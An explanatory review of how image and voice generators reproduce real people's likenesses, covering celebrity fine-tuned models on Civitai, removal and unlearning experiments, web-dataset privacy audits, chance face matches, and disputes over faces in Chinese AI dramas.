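
Comparisons between demographic groups need human judges as well as automatic scores. Alper and colleagues found that automatic scores of facial likeness match people's ratings better for some groups than for others, so a difference in scores could come from the scoring software rather than the image model.

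### Downloadable models of particular people

People who want many pictures of one person can fine-tune an open model and share the result. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Almost all of them were for making realistic pictures of a real person. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, and uploaded almost 2,400 more in December 2024.

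Hawkins and colleagues then manually classified 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and another site, Hugging Face. About 2,080 were models of identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Of the 100 most downloaded models on Civitai, 97 were of women, one was of a man and two were of mixed groups. Almost half of the 100 were of film or television actors, a quarter were of musicians, and most of the rest were of adult film performers or internet personalities. The sites forbid sexual pictures of real people, but about 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and some descriptions suggested sexual uses more openly.

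Demand extended beyond the most famous people. The 100 most popular models had about 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total. The other 34,000 or so averaged nearly 400 each. More than 1,000 models had tags that linked the person to Instagram, and at least one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers. About 2,800 users had uploaded all the models; half had uploaded only one, and one had uploaded 975.

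Some of the most popular models used around 200 photographs, but many were described as using as few as 20, and an ordinary home computer could be powerful enough to train one. Twenty photographs can be enough, even though that is far below the imitation thresholds Verma and colleagues estimated, because each photograph has much more weight in fine-tuning than in the original training.

Flux is worse than SDXL at drawing celebrities from their names alone. Yet 29% of the Flux versions that Hawkins and colleagues classified were models of real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions. By December 2024, the share among new LoRA versions of Flux on Civitai was 44%. Flux's popularity and better picture quality probably explain some of this, but a model's inability to draw people from their names does little to protect them if anyone can download the model and train it on photos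 of them.

The study is limited as evidence about likeness because the researchers, for ethical reasons, did not generate any pictures. The download figures therefore show demand for these models but not how well they worked. Several models may show the same person, so the number of people is smaller than the number of models. But the count also leaves out models that people made privately, and models of classmates, colleagues and former partners are most likely to be among those.

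### Editing photographs of private people

Image editors can reproduce a person without fine-tuning. If someone uploads a photograph and asks for different clothes or a different background, the software can leave the face almost unchanged, so the result still looks like the person. The person's fame, the distinctiveness of their features and the contents of the training data therefore make little difference, and anyone with a single clear photograph online is vulnerable to this.

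Surveys suggest that this kind of abuse already affects people with no public profile, although they do not separate edited photographs from other methods. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of such images. The American figure does not measure how many students were depicted, and many students could have heard of the same incident.

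Both mainstream and specialised products have been involved. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind intimate images made without the subject's consent, cites an NBC News report about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to a letter described in the report, Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. The threat is good evidence that the problem was serious enough for a distributor to act, but it doesn't show how many of the victims were private individuals. Reliable numbers will be hard to get, since victims have good reasons to avoid publicity and many may never learn that the pictures exist.

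## Experiments that remove a person from the data or the model

Researchers can test whether a model's likeness of someone depends on that person's photographs by retraining the model without those photographs and comparing the results. Doing this for everyone in a dataset of 8,192 celebrities would take 8,193 models, one trained on everyone and one for each person left out. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, avoided most of this training by building a generator from many small models and switching off the ones trained on a given person's photographs.

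### How to switch off one person's photographs

Each small diffusion model, or component, trains on a different selection of the data, usually about half of it. To generate a picture, the program gives the same noisy image to every component and averages their estimates of the noise.

Suppose there are four components, and each person's photographs go to two of them. Four components form six different pairs, so up to six people can each have a different pair. If Anna's photographs go to components 1 and 2, switching those off leaves components 3 and 4, which were not trained on her photographs. Everyone else has a different pair, so at least one of the remaining components was trained on theirs. If there are 22 components and each person's photographs go to 11 of them, there are 705,432 combinations. Training 22 small models is therefore enough to remove any one of 8,192 celebrities.

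The researchers generate a picture with all the components, then generate it again from the same random noise with Anna's components switched off. If the two pictures look the same, the original did not depend on her photographs. They repeat this for every person and record the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius:

radius = the largest value of |y − y₋ₚ| over all people p

Here y is the original picture and y₋ₚ is the picture generated without person p. If removing Anna changes a picture by 3, removing Ben changes it by 11 and removing anyone else changes it by less than 2, the radius is 11. A small radius means no single person's photographs made much difference to the picture.

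Dai and Gifford found that such ensembles produced images about as good as those of ordinary diffusion models, although somewhat worse with small datasets.

### How one person's influence shrinks in larger datasets

Dai and Gifford published a larger version of the work in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank as the datasets grew, following an inverse power law:

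radius ≈ C / n^β

Here n is the number of training images, and C and β are positive constants. The researchers call this attribution decay, meaning that removing any one item or group from the training data changes a given output less as the dataset grows.

Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, an article for people who license photographs, reports that researchers removed one image at a time in most of the ensembles, every image of one person in six, and every image by one artist in two. One model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest match was a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing everything by Campin changed the picture substantially. Removing everything by the artist Thomas Jones barely changed a picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks.

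Removing someone from a larger dataset might matter less only because that person makes up a smaller share of the data. In the 2024 experiments, the smaller celebrity datasets had 512 people with about 30 photographs each, while the larger ones had 8,192 people with about 20 each. Dai and Gifford tested this explanation by keeping the removed share constant, and the decay persisted. They also trained 1,282 separate models on small sets of handwritten digits, without using ensembles, and again found decay. This is good evidence that switching off ensemble components does not create the effect, though only for small datasets of simple images.

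The 2024 paper extrapolates the trend to 100 million training images, more than 600 times the largest dataset tested, and predicts a radius of about 7. The researchers measured distances on colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, which have 196,608 values. If the values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 7 is an average difference of about 0.016 per value:

7 / √196,608 ≈ 0.016

That is slightly less than the change from saving a picture as a lower-quality JPEG, so nobody would notice the difference. The prediction assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

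Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features a model learns occur in many training images, so if one image is missing, the others make up for it. If that is right, removing duplicates could increase the influence of the remaining images, even though it reduces copying. The conjecture would also explain how a model can copy a photograph without depending on any particular file. In the earlier example of one portrait on 300 websites, deleting one copy from the training data would hardly affect the output, but deleting all 300 would probably change it.

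The experiments also show that a generated picture's resemblance to a training image is weak evidence that the image influenced it. In large datasets, removing the training image most similar to a generated picture often left the picture almost unchanged. Kaptur reports that for models trained on tens of thousands of images, the closest match was almost never the image whose removal changed the picture most. So someone who finds a generated face that looks like theirs can't conclude from the resemblance alone that the model used their photographs to draw it.

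### Why a portrait requested by name is different

In the celebrity experiments of 2024, removing any one person's photographs changed almost nothing, but the models were not given names. They turned random noise into a face, and thousands of people's photographs could have contributed to it. The result is therefore consistent with a model being able to draw Jodie Foster when given her name.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people with 20 photographs each, and a single number describes each face. Anna's number is 10 and the average for all the photographs is 5. A model that must predict a face without a name does best at high noise by predicting the average. Removing Anna changes that average only slightly:

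(20,000 × 5 − 20 × 10) / 19,980 ≈ 4.995

If the prompt contains Anna's name, the model should predict 10. If all 20 of her photographs were removed from the training data, the model would have to rely on similar names and might predict about 5. Removing only one photograph would leave the prediction at 10. A portrait requested by name can depend heavily on a person's photographs as a group but hardly at all on any one of them.

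Dai and Gifford also found attribution decay in models that respond to text prompts, but neither MIT nor Kaptur mentions prompts that name individual people. A prompt such as "a woman with brown hair" is not a substitute, because it fits many people in the data. The missing experiment is to train an ensemble on captions with names, remove each person in turn, and then ask for that person by name.

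Verma and colleagues' experiment with new politicians suggests what a removal experiment would find. Adding named photographs of a person improved the likeness, so a named likeness can depend on one person's photographs. Attribution decay and identity memorization are therefore compatible.

Researchers measuring a person's influence on a model should remove all of that person's photographs together, because the effects of single photographs do not simply add up. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) make this point about groups such as art styles in *GUDA*. They measure a group's influence on a picture by how much better a model explains the picture after training with the group than without it. Instead of retraining a model without each group, they modify the finished model to approximate the retrained one. This was about 100 times faster on CIFAR-10, and it identified the most influential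 group more reliably than comparing images for similarity.

Murata and colleagues call their method an approximation, not a certified way to delete data. Even their reference models for art styles started from an already trained model, so the comparison shows the effect of leaving a style out of further training. A model that had never encountered the style could behave differently.

### How unlearning changes a trained model

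Deleting photographs from a dataset does nothing to a model that has already learned from them. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or a certain person. Many methods train the model further to minimize a sum of two errors:

total error = forget error + α × retain error

The forget error is high while the model still produces the unwanted material, the retain error rises if the model gets worse at everything else, and α sets the balance between them.

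One common way to make a language model forget a person is to reverse ordinary training, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. Another is to train the model to answer "I don't know". For an image model, the goal is usually to make a celebrity's name have the same effect as a neutral phrase. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how to make training examples for this. The model draws the celebrity, then a program edits each picture using a prompt in which "a man" or "a woman" replaces the name. Each pair of pictures is used to train the model to avoid the original and draw the edited version instead.

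Some methods calculate new weights directly with a formula, while others leave the weights unchanged and alter the numbers inside the network each time it runs. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, do this in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In simplified form, their rule is:

z′ = z − s · max((z − m) · d, 0) · d

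Here z is the encoder's numerical description of a word in the prompt, m is the average description in prompts about other people, and d is a unit vector pointing from m towards the target. The strength s ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose m is (0, 0), d is (0.6, 0.8) and s is 1. A description of (4, 3) has a component of 4.8 in the target's direction. Subtracting 4.8 times d leaves (1.12, −0.84), which has no component in that direction. A description of (4, −3) has none to remove, so it stays the same. The method therefore has little effect on prompts unrelated to the target, but the model keeps everything it learned. Shivam and colleagues intend it for companies that run a model for their users, not for models that people download.

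### How researchers score forgetting

Most tests of whether a celebrity has been erased from a model use software that recognises famous faces. If the method works well, the software should no longer recognise the erased person in the model's pictures but should still recognise others. *TEA* (2026) uses a benchmark in which researchers erase one, five or ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each setting, they generate 250 pictures of the erased people and 2,500 of 100 others.

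A broken model can do well on this score, because a picture without a face counts as not recognised. If 200 of the 250 pictures contain no face and the software recognises the celebrity in 10 of the other 50, the recognition rate is 4% across all the pictures but 20% across those with a face. So researchers should also report how many pictures contain a face. At least 96.8% of TEA's pictures contained a face, which means it mostly replaced the celebrities with other people.

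Other tests differ in how much damage to other people's likenesses they could detect. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* checks only four other people, all film actors, with 64 pictures of each. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) checks 15 other celebrities and asks a vision-language model to rate each resemblance from 0 to 4. It reports that methods perform better when they represent the target in varied ways rather than only by a keyword. For one method, this improved the likenesses of the other celebrities by 8.53% without weakening the erasure.

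The number of people erased also matters, because a company would probably receive removal requests one after another. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tests this by erasing six celebrities in sequence and checking six others. Combining two techniques that limit each change's effect on the rest of the model gave the best results.

All of these scores measure a model's output, and an auditor could add Alper and colleagues' comparison of real and altered names. Erased identities can often be recovered, so a model that scores well on ordinary prompts may still retain what it learned about the person.

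### Damage to people who resemble the target

Erasing one person from a model can make it worse at drawing similar people. Shivam and colleagues measured how similarly Stable Diffusion's text encoder represents pairs of names. The cosine similarity was 0.39 for Barack Obama and Joe Biden, 0.46 for Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, and 0.51 for Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman.

A crude method that removed everything in the direction of Messi's name would also remove part of Ronaldo's. At a similarity of 0.46, the remaining part would have this fraction of its original length:

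√(1 − 0.46²) ≈ 0.89

It would also point about 27 degrees away from the original. Some of what the names share may just mean "footballer" or "man", which the model needs to draw either of them. Shivam and colleagues use a more careful method, measuring from an average of prompts about other people to try to find only the features that distinguish Messi.

In one experiment, researchers erased eight celebrities one at a time, and each time checked for damage to pictures of four similar people and pictures from nine general prompts, such as "professional headshot". They scored seven methods by subtracting the damage to these other pictures from the change in the target's pictures, so higher scores are better. One version of the score uses CLIP, a general image network, and another uses ArcFace, which is made for faces.

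| Method | Net score with CLIP | Net score with ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Shivam and colleagues' method | 0.296 | 0.636 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.279 | −0.077 |
| ESD | 0.262 | 0.138 |
| SAeUron | 0.233 | 0.300 |
| UCE | 0.198 | 0.543 |
| One-Step | 0.106 | 0.136 |
| SLD | 0.003 | 0.093 |

Concept Steerers ranked second on the general score, which uses CLIP, and last on the face score, which uses ArcFace. Its face score was negative, which means it did more damage than erasure. UCE ranked fifth on the general score and second on the face score. CLIP may miss a change from one face to a similar one, so the face score is the better guide to whether a method preserves other people's likenesses. Shivam and colleagues invented both the scores and the winning method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

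In a separate check, the researchers compared faces generated with and without their method from the same prompts and random noise. The average similarity was 0.16 for the erased people and 0.76 for similar people who had not been erased. The software found no face in 20.8% of the erased people's pictures, compared with 3.4% of the others, so some of the apparent success may come from spoiled pictures. The reference faces were also generated by the model, so low similarity is weak evidence of forgetting for celebrities it had never drawn consistently.

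Damage to similar people also depends on where in the network a method acts. Shivam and colleagues' usual method separates the encoder's output into many sparse features before changing it. They compared this with making the same change directly to the encoder's output. Both erased the target about equally well, but similar people kept a face similarity of 0.85 with the sparse features and 0.72 without them. This is encouraging for people who resemble someone who asks for removal, but the similar people in these tests were famous themselves. A private person who looks like an erased celebrity could be affected differently, and the effect would be harder to notice.

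### Why frequent knowledge is harder to remove

A model that has learned about a person from many sources should be harder to change than one that has seen the person only a few times. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, 2025) tested this with biographies of 10,000 invented people, similar to those Allen-Zhu and Li used. They trained language models with 20 million to 210 million parameters. Biographies of one group appeared ten times as often as those of the others, in varied wording.

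The researchers then used questions and answers to make a model forget one type of fact, such as the employers of people in a group. They tested the model with questions and with the beginnings of biographies to complete. After unlearning, the smallest model scored below 20% on questions about both the frequent and the infrequent group. But its score for completing biographies was about 20 points higher for the frequent group, so it had kept much of the information about these people even though it had stopped answering questions about them.

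This difference appeared in models of every size, and larger models kept more of the biographies but answered the questions just as badly. Training a model to say "I don't know" barely affected what it knew, as its biography score never fell below 98%. Unlearning also hurt performance on people the model was not supposed to forget. The smallest model's score fell by 25% on questions about these people and by 10% on completing their biographies.

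Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared close together in that data, then tried to make the model forget 100 common or 100 rare facts. The common facts typically appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. For the same amount of damage to its other abilities, the model forgot the rare facts more thoroughly. In some tests it stopped stating the common facts but could still tell whether they were true.

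The invented biographies are stronger evidence that frequency itself makes knowledge harder to remove, because the researchers chose which people appeared more often, whereas common facts about real countries may differ from rare ones in other ways. Both results fit Dai and Gifford's conjecture about redundancy, since when many sources overlap, removing any one of them could have little effect, and the knowledge as a whole could be hard to remove.

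The results suggest that the people a model reproduces best will also be the hardest to erase, but nobody has tested this directly for faces. Researchers could test it by using the same method to erase celebrities whose training images Verma and colleagues have counted, then comparing how much of each likeness remains.

A benchmark that includes only famous people cannot settle what determines which people a model can reproduce. *RWKU* (2024) tests whether researchers can remove facts about 200 famous people from language models, and includes questions about related subjects that the models should still answer correctly. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the scoring. Researchers remove one person at a time, then compare the model's answers with reference answers by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. They also ask about related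 people and run general tests of knowledge and truthfulness to check that the model still works.

RWKU also tests knowledge about people rather than the ability to write like them. A model that forgets a novelist's birthplace may still imitate the novelist's prose, because it learned the style from the novels. A model may also lose the style but keep the facts, so a developer who wanted to prevent both recall and imitation would need to test them separately.

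### Why retraining does not protect a voice

Even perfectly deleting a person's recordings from the training data does little to stop a speech model from copying that person's voice from a supplied recording. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind, VoiceBox, on about 50,000 hours of speech from roughly 7,000 people. They chose ten of these speakers at random, averaging about 20 minutes of speech each, and tried several ways to stop the model from copying their voices. In each test, they gave the model a three-second sample and compared the voice in the output with the sample.

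| Method | Similarity for the ten speakers | Similarity for other speakers | Word errors for the ten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retraining from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Further training on everyone else | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% |
| Pushing the output away from the original model's | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
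| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Two real recordings of the same person had an average similarity of 0.66, while recordings of different people averaged 0.09. The model retrained without the ten speakers could therefore still copy their voices very well, which is strong evidence that copying them did not require their recordings in the training data.

Low similarity alone does not prove that a method works. Training a model to move its output away from the original model's output reduced similarity to 0.179, but almost half the words were wrong, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned to produce noise.

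Teacher-guided unlearning instead trains the model to replace the voices of the ten speakers with random ones. The original model generates speech from a text without a voice sample, which produces a different voice each time. The new model learns to produce that random voice when it receives the same text with a sample from one of the ten speakers. It is still trained to copy the voice in samples from everyone else. The researchers chose random voices because a fixed replacement might make it possible to trace the output back to the speaker.

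Twenty-five listeners rated the similarity between the voice samples and the model's output from 1 to 5. After unlearning, the average rating for the ten unlearned speakers fell from 4.44 to 1.28, while ratings for other speakers did not fall. The model could also still reproduce people with similar voices. For samples with a similarity above 0.40 to one of the ten speakers, the output's similarity to the sample was 0.622, compared with 0.637 before unlearning. With sample-guided unlearning, which trains the model on recordings of randomly chosen other speakers, the output's similarity to these samples fell to 0.411.

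The method may not work as well on other models. When Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) applied it to F5-TTS in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, similarity for ten erased speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510 after 430 hours of training.

### Protecting someone the model never learned

If a model has never learned a person, there is nothing to delete. The main risk is then that someone supplies samples of the person's voice or face for the model to copy. To prevent that, a developer has to train the system to recognise the person and produce something else, which requires data about them even if the original training data included none.

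Kim and colleagues tested teacher-guided unlearning on a speaker from outside VoiceBox's training data. After unlearning with that person's recordings, similarity to the speaker fell from 0.678 to 0.186. In effect, the unlearning trained the model on a new person so that it would stop copying them. The test involved only one speaker, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

The same problem arises in models that receive an embedding of a face instead of a name, where deleting a name would have no effect. *PIU* (2026) changes one such model, Arc2Face, so that the target's embedding produces the face of another chosen identity. To know which embedding to redirect, the developer must have a picture of the person.

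Lee and colleagues' own method avoids retraining. It stores a description of each person who has asked for protection, based on a single recording. When someone supplies a protected voice, it compares the network's internal activity with the average for 30 other speakers and subtracts much of what is specific to that voice. For ten speakers who were not in the training data, much of the similarity remained, falling from 0.668 to 0.488, while the word error rate rose from 2.0% to 3.3%.

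Other speakers' results stayed exactly the same because the method changes the output only for protected voices. This assumes that the system never mistakes another voice for a protected one, and mistakes become more likely as the register grows. Suppose a stranger's voice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching any given person on the register, and these chances are independent. With 100 people on the register, the chance of at least one false match is:

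1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With 1,000 people, it is about 63%. A stricter match would reduce these errors but miss more recordings of protected people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could restrict others who sound similar.

*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) tested methods for suppressing 1, 15 or 100 speakers in StyleTTS2. The methods were effective for up to 15 speakers but did not solve the worst failures for larger groups. Speakers from the training data were harder to suppress than new ones. Training a model on a voice may therefore make that voice harder to block, even though Kim and colleagues found that removing a voice from the training data barely affects how well the model can copy it.

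## Evidence on people who are not famous

Most tests of what a model has learned about real people use celebrities, published authors or others with a Wikipedia article. A generative model can also affect people with no public profile, in four ways.

| What happens | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorizes a photograph or text about the person | A portrait that hundreds of websites have copied | Dataset audits and extraction tests |
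| The model invents a stranger who happens to resemble the person | A drama character with an estate agent's face | Error rates of face matchers and production records |
| The model makes true or false statements about the person's name | A chatbot invents a criminal record | Repeated questions with real and altered names |
| Someone supplies the person's photographs, recordings or texts | A classmate uploads a photograph to an image editor | Cloning tests, surveys and counts of downloadable models |

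Copying from supplied samples is the best-documented way to reproduce people who are not famous, since researchers have cloned the voices of thousands of people from one short recording each. Most of the other evidence comes from audits, complaints and lawsuits.

### What a web dataset holds on private people

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages that Common Crawl saved between 2014 and 2022. The dataset overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data. In April 2025, the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% sample, or 12.8 million items. They used software to read text in the images and flag personal details, then checked the flagged items by hand because the software often mistook random digits for identity numbers.

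A search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" produced 3,634 images that they could still download. Of these, 805 showed legible documents that were not obvious fakes. For 168, the researchers found an online profile or news article with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title or city. The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so this suggests about 168,000 résumés of real people. A random count of 168 has a standard error of about √168 ≈ 13, and the published range extends about 2.5 times that far on each side:

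(168 ± 32) × 1,000 = 136,000 to 200,000

Hong and colleagues used a larger multiple than the usual 1.96 to correct for making several estimates at once. The range covers only sampling error. The search used English words and left out people without a public profile, so the true number is probably higher.

CommonPool's developers tried to protect people by blurring faces when a user downloads the images, but the user can turn this off. To see how many faces the blurring missed, the researchers ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the first detector had found none, and 854 of those did show a human face. Scaled to the whole dataset, that is about 109 million images (range 100 to 119 million). Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels (about 20 by 20), so a model would learn little about anyone's appearance from many of them.

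A model needs a name as well as a face to link the two. Only 52 of the 854 images had a name in the picture or caption, which suggests roughly 6.7 million such images in the full dataset. Some of those names belong to celebrities, or to someone other than the person in the picture.

The audit also found more sensitive items, including credit cards, passports, driving licences, children's birth certificates, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and condition in the caption. An account in one person's own name had posted a military document containing a social security number, and a separate image site had copied the document. Deleting the original post would have left that copy online, which shows how duplication can grow without the person doing anything. Of the 168 résumés, 20 appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

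### Why being in a dataset is weak evidence of a likeness

The audit is strong evidence that web datasets contain private people's data, but it did not test what any model learned from that data. Identity memorization depends on how many different pictures appear with a person's name, which the audit counted only for famous people. Hong and colleagues searched for the names of about 48,000 people whose Wikipedia biographies exist in at least 15 languages, and found 113,000 items that mentioned one. Scaled up to the full dataset, that is an average of about 2,400 items per name. The typical name probably has far fewer, since a few politicians and stars account for many of the mentions.

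Someone with a résumé and five captioned photographs online is far below the imitation thresholds Verma and colleagues estimated, so it is unlikely, though not impossible, that a model has memorized their identity. Alper and colleagues found little sign of memorization among the least famous people they tested, even though these people all had Wikipedia articles.

Verbatim memorization depends more on duplication, which is mostly invisible in a 0.1% sample. If the dataset contained 300 copies of one estate agent's portrait, the sample would contain an average of 0.3 copies. By the Poisson formula, it would have a 74% chance of containing none, a 22% chance of containing one and only a 4% chance of containing the two or more that an auditor would need to notice the duplication. Finding duplicates reliably requires searching the whole dataset for near-copies, as was done before photographs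 were extracted from Stable Diffusion. Many of those photographs showed recognisable people, but the published figure does not separate celebrities from private people.

### How often a generated face will match a stranger

A generated face can resemble someone whose photograph the model never encountered. If a face matcher wrongly matches a share f of pairs of different people, and N people exist who could match, the expected number of false matches is:

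N × f

If face-matching software has a false-match rate of one in a million, a generated face can be expected to match 100 people in a population of 100 million. Each of them could get a match using a real photograph, even if the model had learned nothing about them. At one in a billion, the expected number falls to 0.1, and the chance of at least one match is about 10%. Many matchers are much less strict. The network that Verma and colleagues chose wrongly matched 3% of pairs of White men in their comparison. At that rate, a face could match 3 million people in a population of 100 million similar men.

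For one woman chosen in advance, a match with any particular generated face remains unlikely. But many faces are in circulation. If dramas contain 50,000 different generated characters, the chance that at least one matches her at a rate of one in a million is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^50,000 ≈ 4.9%

In a population of 100 million, about 4.9 million people would then have a double among the characters. Few of them will ever see their double, and the complaints will come from those few. People who complain will therefore probably bear a strong resemblance to a character, whether or not anyone used their photographs.

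A match can be much stronger evidence when other information narrows the set of possible sources. Suppose a producer is known to have based a character on a photograph of one of these 100 million people. About 101 of them match the character, the source and about 100 others by chance, so a woman who matches has about a 1% chance of being the source. If the producer had access to photographs of only 1,000 people, and she is one of them, the expected number of chance matches in that group is 0.001, so the same resemblance is strong evidence that she is the source.

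These calculations assume that chance matches are equally likely for every face, but generated faces cluster. *AI短剧何以“一张脸演百剧”？* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing newspaper 北京日报, reviewed more than a hundred AI dramas and found leading characters who were almost indistinguishable. An expert at the Beijing Science Center told the newspaper that the output approaches an "aesthetic average" because training data favours attractive, regular faces and producers pick results that suit mainstream taste. A person near that average, the crowded centre of Valentine's face-space, will have far more doubles than the formula predicts, and someone with unusual features will have fewer. A match with a distinctive face is therefore better evidence that the model or its user had a photograph of that person.

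### What would distinguish memorization from chance

To show that a model memorized her face, a complainant needs evidence about how the model behaves or what it trained on. For example, a tester can compare the model's outputs for her real name with its outputs for altered versions of that name. If the prompt has no name, the tester can run the caption or description many times with different random noise and check whether her face keeps appearing.

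Details that do not depend on a person's face, such as a shadow, the background or the way a strand of hair falls, are also useful. If several of these match one photograph, the generated picture probably came from that photograph. The match does not show whether the model memorized the photograph or a user uploaded it.

Training records can help separate the two. A model cannot have memorized a photograph that first appeared after its training data was collected. If the photograph was in the data, the best test would be to retrain the model without it, but retraining is usually too expensive.

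A simpler check is the image's production record, which would list the model version, the prompts, any reference images and the random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). If the text alone reproduces the face, nobody had to upload a photograph, and the likeness is due to either chance or memorization. If the face appears only with a reference image, the likeness came from that image.

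### Disputes over faces in Chinese AI dramas

Disputes in China show how rarely such evidence is available. In March 2026, a model known online as Qihai and a blogger known as Baicai, who posts about traditional Chinese dress, accused the makers of an AI-generated series, *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, of taking their faces from photographs on social media. In the series, the character resembling Baicai is greedy, and the one resembling Qihai abuses women and animals. RTÉ's *'Clearly me'* identifies Qihai as Christine Li, 26, and describes her as bewildered, then angry and afraid, at seeing herself portrayed this way.

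The series ran on Hongguo, a short-drama app from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. TechNode's *ByteDance short drama platform responds to AI face theft claims* (2026) reports that the platform reviewed the complaint for 72 hours and concluded that the producer could not show it had used its source material properly. Hongguo removed the series and barred the producer from uploading anything new for 15 days. It based this decision on its own rules and contracts and did not determine how the producer made the faces. According to 周's *AI短剧频频被指“融脸”* (2026), Baicai sued and settled before trial, while Qihai's case was still undecided in late November.

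Qihai also says that fans keep sending her advertisements with faces that have her proportions and her mole but differ in small details. She suspects that the producer trained a model on her photographs and that Chinese image generators have now memorized her face, so that a prompt such as "model with a mole on her face" will produce her likeness indefinitely.

No published test supports this. Fine-tuning one copy of a model does not change other people's copies, and a few dozen photographs would be a tiny share of a large model's training data. The later faces could also be chance resemblances, which her fans are now looking for, or they could come from people who uploaded her pictures. A tester could run her suggested prompts several hundred times on each of the main generators and compare the faces with hers and with those of other models who have moles. If her face appeared much more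 often than theirs, her explanation would deserve serious attention.

Both sides of another dispute have spoken publicly. 华龙网's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门* (2026) reports that Ms Feng, a little-known advertising actress in Beijing, in July saw a drama whose heroine seemed to share her mouth, nose, ears and face shape. She thought a few loose strands of hair fell exactly as in a portrait she had posted two years earlier. She then discovered that an employee of the production company was one of her contacts on the messaging app WeChat and could have seen the portrait.

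The company denied using her face. The employee said the company had hundreds of performers, most of whom had licensed their faces for AI, and didn't need a stranger's. The drama's creator said she had never met Feng or seen her posts, and that the employee worked in a different department. She refused to publish her prompts and workflow because they were confidential, but said she had given them to the platform, which found no infringement. The company has sued Feng for damaging its reputation, and the heroine now has a different face.

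The WeChat contact would matter a great deal if the creator had access to the employee's feed, because it would shrink the group of possible sources from millions to perhaps a few thousand. But Feng searched for a connection only after noticing the resemblance, and an advertising actress probably has contacts at many media companies. The strands of hair could be better evidence if an overlay of the two pictures shows a precise match. Viewers who compared the pictures online disagreed about whether the two women looked alike. The workflow would probably settle the matter, and a court could examine it without making it public.

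Two ordinary viewers with similar suspicions told 北京日报 that characters resembled them, and both remembered uploading photographs to AI photo-editing or dress-up apps. Millions of people have used such apps, so the uploads are weak evidence for their suspicions unless people who find doubles are more likely to have used the apps than everyone else.

Producers give conflicting accounts of how the faces arise. One told 周 that his company describes an age, a look and a face shape to the model and chooses from the results, or uses an actor's licensed face. Workers quoted by 华龙网 said that image makers commonly blend in the features of stars or influencers, and adjust them if the software detects too close a match. In *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战* (市象, 2026), a producer says that characters come to resemble stars for single frames even when his team has licensed other faces, and that fixing this is expensive.

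That last explanation is plausible for stars, though it is also convenient for producers. A model that has learned a celebrity's face from thousands of pictures might produce it without being given the name, so the resemblance could be unintended without being chance. The explanation is much weaker for someone like Feng, whom a general model is unlikely to have learned. In her case, it is more likely that someone gave the model her photograph or that the resemblance is a coincidence.

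The scale of the problem for private people is unknown. Hongguo says it had blocked, removed or corrected 43,992 works with suspected likeness violations by October 2026. 李 (2026), in *AI短剧“盗脸”病，及早治*, points out that these violations are only suspected and that ordinary people may never discover that a drama has used their face. A platform can check new dramas against photographs of well-known actors, but it has no comparable collection for everyone else.

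### The coincidence defence in court

In March 2026, the Beijing Internet Court announced the outcome of a case in which it had considered a claim of chance resemblance. An actress had sued a production company and a broadcaster over two segments of a 44-episode drama. 法治日报's *AI “盗脸”，不能只靠事后追责* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case and names her as Dilraba Dilmurat, one of China's best-known actresses.

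*Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* (Cao, 2026) reports that the producer said it had used only prompts like "pretty journalist" and that the resemblance was "statistically probable". The producer also said that it had removed the segment promptly and caused no harm. The broadcaster argued that it had bought the distribution rights and had no part in making the drama. When the court asked the defendants to demonstrate how the face was made, they could not, citing technical and account problems. The court ordered both companies to apologise and pay compensation.

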